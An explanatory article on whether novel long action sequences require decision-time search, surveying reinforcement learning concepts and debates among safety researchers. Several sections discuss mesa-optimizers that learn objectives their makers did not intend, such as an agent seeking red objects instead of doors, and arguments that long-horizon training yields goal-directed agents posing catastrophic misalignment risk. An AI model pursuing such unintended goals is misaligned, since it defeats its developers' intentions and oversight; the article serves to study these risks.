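# Do New, Long Action Sequences Require Search? The Combinatorial Argument Against Reactive Policies

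## Reactive policies and decision-time search

A reactive policy maps an agent's present situation directly to its next action. In decision-time search, which is slower, the agent generates several candidate actions or plans, predicts the result of each, and acts on the best. Researchers in artificial intelligence have argued since the 1980s about how much reactive policies can do, mainly in long tasks. A long task can require familiar actions in an order that never came up in training. According to the combinatorial argument, stored responses cannot cover such tasks, so a capable learner must search among possible courses of action when it acts. The opposing view is that an agent can complete a sequence nobody has ever seen by following a good enough rule for choosing each step.

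Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take.

### States, actions and policies

Suppose a robot is in a maze of 100 square cells with one exit. Its actions are to move north, south, east or west. Its state is everything about the present situation that affects what will follow from each action. If the walls never change, the state is just the cell the robot is in, so there are 100 states. If a door opens only with a key, the state must also include whether the robot has the key, so there are 200. Given the complete state, knowing how the robot got there doesn't help predict what will follow from its actions. Problems of this form are called Markov decision processes. As Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, assuming a complete state loses no generality in principle, because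 the state can always be enlarged to include the entire past.

A policy is a rule that gives the next action from the current state, or from the history so far. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The horizon is the number of steps over which results count. If there is a fixed limit of, say, sixty moves, the state must also include the number of moves left, because a detour to fetch the key may be worthwhile with fifty moves left but not with five. If there is no fixed limit, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can serve a similar purpose by reducing the weight of later rewards: a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the shorter route is better. A discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of roughly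 T steps, which is about 100 in this example.

A policy for reaching one exit is of little use when the exit moves. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), takes the goal g as an input along with the state, so one policy can send the robot to any cell the user names. As a table for the 100-cell maze, it would have 10,000 entries, one for each pair of current and target cells. Goals don't have to be places, and Murphy's examples include goals in plain English, such as shearing a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that build long behaviour from shorter pieces, defines a goal as a vector together with a reward function that scores states and a continuation function that sets the timescale for reaching it.

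### What a cached response can be

The definition of a policy doesn't limit how it chooses an action, so a policy can be a table or a program that simulates ten thousand futures before every move. The relevant contrast is therefore between reactive policies and policies that search. A reactive policy computes its next action directly, with a bounded amount of work per step, and doesn't compare candidate courses of action. The operations researcher Warren Powell makes nearly the same distinction in *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*. Of his four classes of policy, PFAs are the only class that maps a state to a decision without solving an optimization problem.

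Critics and defenders alike often describe reactive behaviour as a store of "cached responses", but the phrase covers several kinds of policy that behave quite differently on new cases. The simplest is a lookup table, which has one row for each state and an action in each row. Filling in one row doesn't help with any other, so the table has no action for a state whose row is empty. Tables also grow quickly as variables are added. Powell's example is a rule system for patients, in which the rules have to cover age, weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and so on, and each further variable multiplies the number of combinations. In the maze, adding ten doors that can each be open or shut raises the number of states from 100 to 102,400, and adding thirty raises it above a hundred billion.

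Unlike a lookup table, a trained neural network doesn't store a separate action for each state. It computes an action from the state using adjustable parameters, and changing one parameter alters the response in many states. So it returns an action even in states that weren't part of its training, though whether that action is right depends on how well what it learned carries over. Even a very simple formula can do this. The PID controller, a common device for holding a temperature or flow at its target, uses three parameters to weigh the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, and it can respond to an unlimited range of readings. Powell mentions a much larger example, a network that Amazon used to plan inventories for 10,000 products at a time. An objection to lookup tables therefore applies to networks only with a further premise about how badly networks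 generalize.

Memory also affects what a reactive policy can do. If the robot's camera shows only what is in front of it, the same picture of a door may fit many places in the maze, each of which calls for a different move. Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing. No rule from the current picture to an action can be right in all of those places, however long the training. A policy with memory can do better because it can respond differently to identical views. It may take the last few pictures together as its input, which loses whatever happened before them, or it may use a recurrent network, which passes an internal summary of the past from each step to the next. A policy with memory is still reactive as long as it weighs no alternatives, even though its behavior can look like deliberation from outside.

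Some cases are borderline. One common design learns an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward from taking each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The robot in the maze would compare four estimates before every step. It would have learned them during training and would simulate nothing when choosing a move, and researchers generally class such a system as reactive. If the robot instead used a map to work out which cell each move leads to, and compared the values of those four cells, it would be doing the smallest possible amount of planning.

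### Two meanings of search

In the narrow sense, search means evaluating several candidates and returning the best. A robot with a map can list all 64 sequences of three moves, trace each one, and take the first step of the sequence that ends nearest the exit. For ten moves, the list would have more than a million entries, so practical methods do not list every sequence. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, always extends the route with the shortest estimated total length, which is the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance left. Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use, simulates many continuations and runs more simulations of the moves that have done well so far.

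The classical planning programs of artificial intelligence already searched in this way. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls such a process selection and distinguishes it from control, though people describe both as optimization. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each before committing to one. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile or a thermostat, follows a single path and has to correct itself along the way. Demski adds that one can contain the other. A chess program is a controller, because every move it plays in a game counts, but it uses a selection process internally to choose its moves. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, treats search in this sense as a matter of degree. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is, with A* near one end and a thermostat at the other.

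The broad sense of search does not require generating candidate plans and discarding the bad ones. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth counts as search any process that takes in a problem from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that solves it. His main example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. A planner with a full calendar and a dozen shops around town can sensibly find a free hour first, preferably just before going home because of the frozen food, and then pick a shop that is close. Each constraint rules out many plans, most of which the planner never considers.

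In the comments on Vendrov's essay, Vendrov and Wentworth argued over which sense of "search" is the right one. Vendrov objected that the broad definition includes Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying any candidate answers, and another commenter complained that it seemed to include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, and that the safety arguments about search were always about general problem solving. They also disagreed about human problem solving. A person may directly evaluate a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest, which Vendrov calls "not very search-like" and Wentworth considers search at its most capable.

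Part of the dispute over the combinatorial argument is about whether "search" is meant in the narrow or the broad sense. Suppose a goal-conditioned policy could reach any goal in any maze by choosing each step directly. In the narrow sense, this policy would refute the claim that new sequences require search. In the broad sense, the policy would itself come close to being a search process, since it takes goals from a wide class and produces a successful course of action. The claim would then be true almost by definition. An experiment could therefore contradict the combinatorial argument only if "search" is meant in the narrow sense.

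### Search in training and search when acting

Search may have produced a policy that does no searching when it acts. An engineer can run a shortest-path algorithm over a maze in advance, store the best move for every cell in a table, and give the robot only the table, so that it just looks up each move. Computing the table is an example of background planning, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as using a model (something that predicts how the environment will respond to actions) to improve the agent while it is not interacting with the real environment. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model during the interaction to choose its next action.

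Training usually involves another kind of search. The learning algorithm, typically gradient descent, searches possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that score well on the training objective. This search compares versions of the network and ends before the finished network is given a new maze. Some systems search both during training and at decision time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trains its network to imitate the results of a tree search, then runs a tree search again using the network during play.

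Whether decision-time planning does better than background planning depends on the setting. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two for domains that require fast responses. Their findings suggest that decision-time planning does worse in the classical versions of both, but that in modern versions it can do as well or better, both when the agent has to learn its model as it goes and when it has to transfer what it learned to a new task. Transfer is the setting closest to the combinatorial argument, whose proponents can accept that search in training produces strong policies but deny that planning done beforehand can anticipate a combination that appears only later.

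### Mesa-optimizers and search without a search program

The answer matters to people concerned with AI safety because a system that searches for ways to reach an objective may hold an objective its makers did not intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that runs an optimization process, such as a search for good plans. Their example is again a maze, in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a door and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things therefore earn the same reward in training, but in a new maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

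A reactive policy could make the same mistake by steering toward red out of habit. Search is a particular worry because it can find new and effective ways to pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike any in training. How much of the danger depends on search is unsettled. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Demski thinks a powerful controller without internal search could also be badly misaligned, though it would not plan a betrayal.

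On their definition, a system counts as an optimizer because of its internal computation, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't optimize anything, and a lookup table that learns each answer separately can never be a mesa-optimizer, whatever its answers achieve. Neural networks are harder to classify, because a network with no search program attached may still search internally. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of its action values, and suggest that training might produce something similar in a network that wasn't designed to search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) offer a test for such cases that doesn't require a separate model of the environment. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting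 their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They report that a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with no planner attached, meets all three conditions.

A network can in principle carry out a search within a single forward pass, which is one run of an input through its layers to produce an output. Transformers, the design behind current language models, leave little room for this. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, explains that information in a forward pass moves only upward through the layers, which strictly limits the number of sequential steps. A routine that the search needs several times, such as one for evaluating positions, has to be learned separately in each place the network uses it. Recurrent networks are less restricted because they can store intermediate results and continue from them at the next step.

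A language model that reasons in text can search in the narrow sense, even though each word comes from a bounded computation. It reads its own earlier words back in as input, so it can write down two approaches to a task, work out where each would lead and keep the better one. Slides from a 2024 course on MIT OpenCourseWare list chain-of-thought reasoning among methods of search, next to Monte Carlo tree search. Whether the model counts as reactive depends on whether the action is the next word or the decision at the end of the text.

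## The case that new action sequences require search

The combinatorial argument begins with a count. An agent that chooses among b actions at each of T steps can produce b^T different sequences. For the maze robot, with four moves and thirty steps, that is 4^30, or about 10^18. A training set of a trillion different sequences would contain fewer than one in a million of them. The rest of the argument builds on this number:

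1. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of the sequences for a long task.
2. The sequence that a new long task needs was therefore almost certainly not in training.
3. A stored mapping from situations to actions yields only what training put there.
4. So an agent that succeeds at the new task must work out the sequence on the spot, by searching among possible courses of action.

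The number of possible sequences is not enough to establish premise 2. A robot that carries mail down the same corridor every morning could also move in 10^18 ways, but it needs the same sequence each day. The argument therefore applies to tasks that differ enough from earlier ones to need a different sequence, and in which few sequences succeed. If many succeeded, a familiar one would often work. Premise 3 is true of a recording of past behaviour, but the main dispute is whether it is also true of a network that computes each action from the current state.

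Many writers on AI safety also claim that training will produce systems that search. This doesn't follow even if success requires search. Training might fail to produce a successful system, or engineers might attach a search program themselves, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, which makes it less necessary for the network to learn one.

### Optimizing in training or at run time

The best-known argument for the further claim starts from Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that reaching any given level of performance takes some minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so picking one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. A reader of the forum version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, asked how many halvings gradient descent performs. Another suggested looking at the share of all possible parameter settings that perform at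 least as well as the trained network. If one in 1,024 does, training has supplied ten bits.

The learning algorithm can do this work in advance by tuning the policy, or the trained system can do it at run time by selecting among actions. Hubinger and colleagues expect most of it to happen in training when developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it. The result would be a network of finely tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb. They expect more of it to happen at run time in diverse, branching environments, because heuristics have to work in every situation the system meets, while a system that searches only has to find a good action for its current situation. A system that searches can also adapt to a new situation immediately, whereas the learning algorithm can change the policy only afterwards.

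They illustrate this with a small model. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which requires a completely distinct policy. The learning algorithm has P bits of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on giving the system the ability to do x bits of optimization at run time. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the policy, and the learning algorithm has to divide them among all N instances, because nothing it learns about one helps with another. The system doesn't have to divide its own x bits, since it can direct them all at the instance it faces. The total optimization for each instance is then

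(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose training provides P = 1,000 bits, and a search ability uses 300 of them but provides 50 bits for each instance at run time. Each of the N instances then gets 1,000/N bits without search and 700/N + 50 bits with it.

| Number of instances (N) | Tuned heuristics only | With search |
|---|---|---|
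| 2 | 500 | 400 |
| 6 | 167 | 167 |
| 20 | 50 | 85 |
| 100 | 10 | 57 |

Search does better when its run-time benefit x exceeds f(x)/N, the tuning each instance loses when search is added. Here that happens when N is above 300/50, or 6. This condition doesn't depend on P, so with the same search ability, a larger training budget would raise both columns without moving the crossover.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. Suppose the 100 instances in the last row fall into five families, each of which needs only one policy. The learning algorithm then divides its tuning five ways instead of a hundred, and heuristics win by 200 to 190. A forum reader tentatively raised this objection, citing GPT-2, an early language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. The assumption is also close to premise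 3 of the combinatorial argument. Because it rules out from the start that a policy tuned on some instances will work on others, the result can't be evidence that tuned policies fail to generalize.

Hubinger and colleagues also assume that f(x) hardly depends on N, because an optimization algorithm looks much the same in any environment. One reader called this "blatantly false". An efficient search procedure has built-in knowledge of its domain, and some problems that are intractable in general become easy if they have a particular structure. The reply was that the number of bits needed for search would indeed vary somewhat with the environment, and that this was a question of degree. But if each further instance added 50 bits to the number needed for the search ability in the example, search would never catch up. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying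 assumptions" and offer it only as a sketch of why diversity might favour search.

### The chess prediction

In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi all ran a tree search that their designers had written. A DQN, a network that chooses its actions by learned estimates Q(s,a), has no such built-in search. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if a straightforward DQN could be trained to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn to perform something like a tree search internally. After a reader pointed out that a big enough network could store the best move for every position, they added the condition of reasonable computational limits.

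The same reader expected a very large bundle of learned heuristics to play well without anything like an internal tree search. The reply was that heuristics can do pretty well but adding optimization does better, and that the disagreement depends on what counts as playing well and as a tree search. Without agreed thresholds, the prediction is hard to refute. Researchers have since trained strong chess networks that play without an attached search program, but playing strength alone doesn't show how a network chooses its moves.

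Another reader proposed a game in which heuristics seem bound to fail. It starts with an empty string of text. On each turn, a player adds A or B to the string, and a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the result with a code that has no visible relation to it. After ten turns, the first player wins if the code's first binary digit is 1. In a one-player version with a random starting string, about half of the 1,024 possible sequences win, but there is no known way to tell which without computing the codes. A player who guesses will win about half the time, while a player who can compute the codes can try sequences until one wins, which takes two tries on average. The defender of heuristics agreed that such tasks exist and limited the claim to "realistic" ones, but couldn't yet define that term.

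The scrambling game meets the distinct-policy assumption almost perfectly, since knowing what works from one starting string doesn't help a player find what works from another. Chess meets it less well, because a passed pawn or an exposed king means much the same thing in thousands of positions. The combinatorial argument therefore applies more strongly to long tasks that resemble the scrambling game than to those that resemble chess.

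### Search as a compact policy

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from simplicity. Learning algorithms tend to favour simple policies, and a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. Directions through a maze take two bits per move, so a route of a million moves takes two million bits, while a program that finds a route through any maze can fit in a few thousand bits. Training with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even from a single maze. The saving is largest when the details of a task vary but its general features don't, as in chess, and there is none when the task has no regularities, as in classifying random noise.

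*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, states this argument more strongly, claiming that encoding a policy directly for varied environments would require exponentially more parameters than a compact optimizer that adapts through search. It gives no derivation, although the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg had published a counting bound of this kind in the 1980s. Even where a direct encoding would be enormous, search may not be the only short alternative. For example, a robot that keeps its left hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, and that rule is shorter than a search program.

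Wentworth argues more fully that compactness favours search, in his broad sense of the word. He begins with the example of a colleague who, over a couple of years, built a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. The colleague did most of these things only once, so practice at each task can't explain the success.

A general search process needs heuristics to be efficient, but heuristics tend to be specialized. Straight-line distance is a good guide for a driver but no help to someone moderating an online debate. Wentworth answers that general methods can produce heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, in which the searcher ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. For example, a robot in a maze can first ignore the walls, so that the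 shortest route is a straight line to the exit. It can then put the walls back and explore first in the directions that shorten the straight-line distance. Wentworth also observes that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a few heuristics can serve many goals. A person with little free time, for instance, does well to choose a time slot first, whether the plan is a meeting, a workout or a film.

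The last part of Wentworth's argument is that solving a problem often involves solving smaller ones. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A procedure that accepts any destination can find both routes, but one with Seattle built in can't be reused for Sacramento. Because breaking problems into smaller ones is widely useful, and one reusable procedure takes less space than many special ones, he expects training in varied environments to favour a search process that can take different goals. Such a process could still make heavy use of cached responses, and he expects it to store solutions to recurring subproblems because that makes search faster.

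Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the essay, added a reason closer to the combinatorial argument. Agents in the real world often face situations for which they couldn't have memorized even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, selection will favour agents that can cope with such situations, whether or not a general method is also the most compact. Wentworth agreed that the essay had left out something important. However, this is a reason to expect generality, and it supports search only if no other kind of policy can generalize well enough.

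Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, conceded part of the case. Because there are general methods for producing heuristics, he now thought trained systems were substantially more likely to contain algorithms like A*. He thought the point about subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same routine repeatedly, and he still rejected the argument from compactness. He argued that gradient descent with weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, finds networks with small parameters, which is different from finding networks with short descriptions. If training favoured compact policies, he said, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed only about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two could already reflect a strong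 preference for compactness, and that unpublished mathematics suggested that having small parameters and having a short description might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov said that a proof of this would matter a great deal to his view. The compactness argument for search therefore depends on whether gradient descent favours networks with short descriptions, which is unsettled.

### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

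The number of possible sequences is a problem for an agent only if few of them work. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, include this condition in their definition of a hard task. Such a task takes many actions, and only a very small fraction of the possible action sequences succeed. The person who sets the task can describe the outcome but not the steps, and the agent needs a wide range of skills and must do things it never did in training. Their examples are on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Discoveries made during such work change the steps that follow. For example, the designer of a fusion rocket may test the steel, find it inadequate, and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another.

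Barnett and Gillen give two arguments against preparing all the responses in advance. The first is that working out a strategy for every possible obstacle takes a great deal of computation, whereas an agent that waits to see which obstacle comes up has to work out only one. How much computation waiting saves depends on how strongly the obstacles interact. If thirty things can each go right or wrong, and the best response depends on the whole combination, complete preparation means working out about a billion strategies. If each fault has its own remedy whatever else has gone wrong, complete preparation takes only thirty.

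Their second argument would hold even if computation were unlimited. If the developers can't list every kind of obstacle, a new kind may appear, and none of the prepared strategies may work on it. An agent that stores its goal can at least try to understand the new obstacle and compute a way around it. This argument is harder for a defender of stored responses to answer than the first. But as a reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected, search generalizes well only if the agent can correctly identify its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. AlphaZero has the exact rules of chess for every position, however unusual, while an agent facing a new kind of obstacle may have no accurate model of it.

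Barnett and Gillen conclude that a capable agent will behave approximately as a consequentialist, not that it must contain a search algorithm. They mean that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it acts to bring about certain outcomes. In their formal definition, once an observer knows the relevant future state, knowing which actions the agent took adds almost no information about whether it reached its goal. A thermostat satisfies this definition in its small domain, because once we know the room's temperature, knowing when the heater ran adds no information about whether the room is at its target. Their reasoning refers to calculating strategies "on-the-fly", but a network that computes a good response to an unfamiliar input would also fit that description.

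Nate Soares makes a similar behavioural argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), which is that long plans keep running into obstacles, so an agent that reliably completes them must return to its target after each setback. Soares says that such an agent "wants" the outcome in a behaviourist sense and makes no claim about its internal states. The online supplement to his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Resources for Chapter 3*, uses the word in the same way, for an AI that anticipates obstacles and steers reliably toward certain outcomes. These arguments can be right even if the combinatorial argument is wrong, since a good enough reactive policy could steer around obstacles too.

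*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* comes closer to a claim about mechanism by arguing that long tasks require "stepping back", the ability to drop an approach that no longer looks promising and choose another way to reach the higher-level goal. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, tree search does this by switching from one line of play to a more promising one. Dropping an approach after trying it in the world is different, because the agent has already used the time and may not be able to undo the effects. A policy can drop an approach this way by responding to signs of failure, without comparing any plans beforehand.

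### Restatements for language models

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that influencing the world over long horizons requires acting as a coherent agent that optimizes for long-term goals, so enough reinforcement learning on such tasks is likely to create such agents. At the start of 2024 he gave this route to misalignment a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic, and in November 2025 he still considered it the most concerning of the three routes he discussed. By his account, developers had done little training on long real-world tasks and so had not yet really encountered this problem, which left the argument largely a prediction.

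*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds more directly on the combinatorial argument. It treats a language model that reasons step by step as a greedy policy, which scores the available actions and takes the highest-scoring one. The paper proves that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. If the policy scores action A above action B in some state, one can construct an environment in which A leads to a dead end worth nothing and B leads to a reward as large as one likes. Beam search, which keeps several of the highest-scoring partial sequences, also fails if enough poor first steps score above the good one. In another constructed class of environments, a policy that simulates one step ahead finds the best course, while every policy that relies only on the step scores earns nothing.

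The proofs don't assume that the score reflects future reward. If the score were an exact version of the Q(s,a) estimates described earlier, the highest-scoring action would be the best one at every step, and the greedy policy would be optimal. The policy that looks ahead also gets to use the true rules of the environment, which the scores need not reflect. Wang and colleagues therefore prove that shortsighted scores are dangerous, but they leave open whether training can produce farsighted ones. The beam search result is also a problem for a simple version of the combinatorial argument. Beam search generates and compares candidates, but it still fails because it judges them by the same shortsighted scores.

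The experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, had to answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a network of linked facts. When the model chose one step at a time, accuracy fell quickly as the required path grew longer. Beam search helped only a little, while lookahead made accuracy fall more slowly. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the first step. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all three methods did equally well, and when they forced a tempting wrong one, all three failed. This is good evidence that the model's judgement of single steps was shortsighted, but much weaker evidence about models with extensive training on long tasks.

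*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, presents search as one side of a trade-off, whereas in the combinatorial argument it is a requirement. Agents that commit early to a full plan gain coherence but are fragile when something unexpected happens. Agents that search, or that alternate between planning and acting, are more robust, but they use more computation and sometimes lose the coherence that a long task needs.

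### Whether training would find a search procedure

Even if search were the best way to do a task, gradient descent might not find it, because it improves a network through small changes, each of which generally has to help. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves performance. A half-built planner may do worse than the heuristics it would replace, in which case training would keep the heuristics.

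Hubinger and colleagues predict that whether a system learns to search also depends on its design, even when the task is the same. A penalty on the length of the policy's description should favour search, while a penalty on computing time should favour answers worked out in advance. Memory, as in recurrent networks, should help search. They also conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be an optimizer, though they call this speculative.

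Training could also stop somewhere between stored plans and full search. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue, one participant describes a spectrum of algorithms, from a program that repeats a memorized sequence of actions to one that chooses every action on the spot by reasoning backward from its goal. The other participant expects a less tidy system, one that has learned to combine its existing cognitive habits so effectively that, within a certain domain, it behaves as if it were choosing actions for their consequences.

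## The case that reactive policies are enough, and the case for a mixture

According to the compactness argument, training favours search because a search program is a short description of complicated behaviour. But a short program can take a very long time to run. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but on a list of twenty items it would need about 2 × 10^18 shuffles on average. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this preference has made search look like a more natural outcome of training than it is.

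### Search under a fixed budget

Before training starts, engineers fix a network's size and therefore the amount of computation in each run. Vendrov's illustrative figures are 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to give the best approximate answers within those limits. It gives little or no preference to a network with a shorter description unless that network also performs better.

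Any search has to fit within the same limits. Suppose a network needs five of its 50 steps to predict the result of one move in the maze. It can then look at most ten moves ahead, and only if it does nothing else. If each predicted state takes a kilobyte, it can hold a hundred of them, which is fewer than the 256 possible sequences of four moves. The network also can't use those same steps and memory to recognize dead ends or apply other rules that pick a good move directly. Vendrov therefore thinks training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" rather than search, though he says nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic environments.

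In the comments, Vladimir Nesov defended a preference for short descriptions on other grounds. He argued that more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple behaviour than a complicated one, so training that starts from a random setting is more likely to arrive at the simple one. Vendrov replied with the example of a model that is a single N × N matrix of numbers. Some matrices can be described more briefly than by listing all their entries, but a random matrix almost never can, so the preference for simplicity would be negligible. The example shows that Nesov's argument needs further assumptions, but these may hold for real deep networks, which are much more complex than a single matrix.

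Vendrov grants an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving mazes that change at random. A new random maze has no shortcuts to learn, so a reactive policy could gain little from the computation that search would use. Even a mild preference for simple programs could then lead the network to learn to search. This is a large concession to the combinatorial argument, which is strongest for such tasks. The two sides disagree about how many long tasks resemble random mazes.

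The budget also applies only to a single run of the network. Recurrent networks and language models that write out their reasoning can keep comparing options over many runs, so Vendrov's argument is much weaker against that kind of search.

### The steam engine objection

One commenter doubted that people could have been so successful without search, and asked what an equally capable algorithm that didn't search would look like. Vendrov admitted that he had only vaguely suggested hierarchical control, in which high-level controllers set targets for lower ones. His best example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, which he thought very likely chose its actions without evaluating many possibilities. He credited people's success to culture. Language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge across generations, so no individual has to be especially good at search.

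The commenter agreed that culture matters but replied that a bundle of heuristics can't build a steam engine unless long evolutionary trial and error has supplied the heuristics. People built steam engines without "generations of breeding better steam-engine-engineers".

This is the strongest reply in the discussion, and it fits the combinatorial argument well. A steam engine combines a boiler, a cylinder and a pump, all of which people had used before. Culture explains how inventors learned about the parts, but nobody could have taught them a combination that didn't exist yet. They might have compared complete designs in their heads, but an inventor can also build an engine, see where it leaks and fix it, which is closer to control than to selection among candidates. The example is therefore good evidence that people can produce new combinations without being bred for them, but weaker evidence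 about how they do it.

Vendrov suspected that the remaining disagreement was about definitions. The commenter was confident that AlphaZero's network performs search even when it plays without its tree search. Vendrov expected that it didn't, but he noted that the network is trained to imitate the results of a search, so it might fail in similar ways. He then said that by search he roughly meant behaving as if iterating over solutions, especially in situations unlike those in training. This test is looser than the definition in his essay, which concerns the system's internal process, and researchers could apply it without examining the network's internals.

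Another commenter asked why a system had to use either pure search or no search, and expected networks to learn a great many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. Vendrov agreed that there is a continuum. Planning researchers had explored systems between these extremes decades earlier.

### Reaction plans as caches

In the 1980s Marcel Schoppers considered a robot that has to stack blocks while a baby wanders about knocking them over. A fixed sequence of actions fails as soon as the baby interferes. Schoppers proposed a universal plan, which gives the robot a reaction to each situation it might face, so the baby's actions determine which reactions the robot carries out and in what order. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he describes one universal plan as a compact representation of every classical plan, each of which starts from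 one particular situation and commits to a course of action.

Matthew Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the number of situations grows too fast for anyone to prepare a response to each. He also doubted that the responses would be simple. If the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on details such as whose baby it was, since people can discipline their own children more effectively than someone else's.

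Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that the two approaches trade time against space. A cache stores the result of a slow computation for later use. Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) had already listed caching among the main ways for an intelligent system to get more out of limited resources. A universal plan caches reactions to whole classes of situations, so the agent responds faster on average but uses more memory. Schoppers considered both extremes undesirable and argued for moving some way towards more memory.

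Ginsberg had already conceded much of this. He objected to preparing a response to every situation, but said he would not argue that an agent couldn't prepare for all the reasonably likely ones, "or even for all the vaguely likely ones". In the remaining situations, an agent must either plan again when something unexpected happens or accept that its designers' choices will permanently limit what it can do. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished pure reactive plans, which cover all situations, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning.

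How much this concession matters depends on the length of the task. Suppose an agent has stored responses for 99 percent of the situations it meets, and the gaps, where it has no stored response, occur independently. It then has an 82 percent chance of completing a 20-step task without meeting a gap, but only a 13 percent chance for a 200-step task. A lookup table that covers only likely situations is therefore not enough for a long task. But the 200-step task has only two gaps on average, so an agent that could plan at those steps would still look up nearly all its actions. A neural network may not need to plan even there, because it may respond correctly to an unfamiliar situation.

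### Planning as a stored response

Nils Nilsson proposed combining the two methods simply by making "plan" one of the stored actions. A robot with such a table reacts at once in familiar situations and calls a planning program in others. Ginsberg agreed that this got around the problem, but thought the table would then be just a compact way to store plans the agent already had, and that Nilsson would need to show that an agent has so many of them that compactness matters. Ginsberg suspected that most of the effort goes into deciding what to do when no stored plan applies.

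Nilsson later described a closer connection between the two parts in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994). A teleo-reactive program is a list of rules ordered by closeness to a goal, and the robot running it always acts on the highest rule whose condition holds. In one example, the goal is to grab a bar. Under the top rule, the robot does nothing if it is already holding the bar. Under the next, it grabs the bar if it is in position and facing it. The rules further down get it into position. If another robot moves the bar, a lower rule applies and the robot continues from there. If another robot hands it the bar, it skips the remaining steps.

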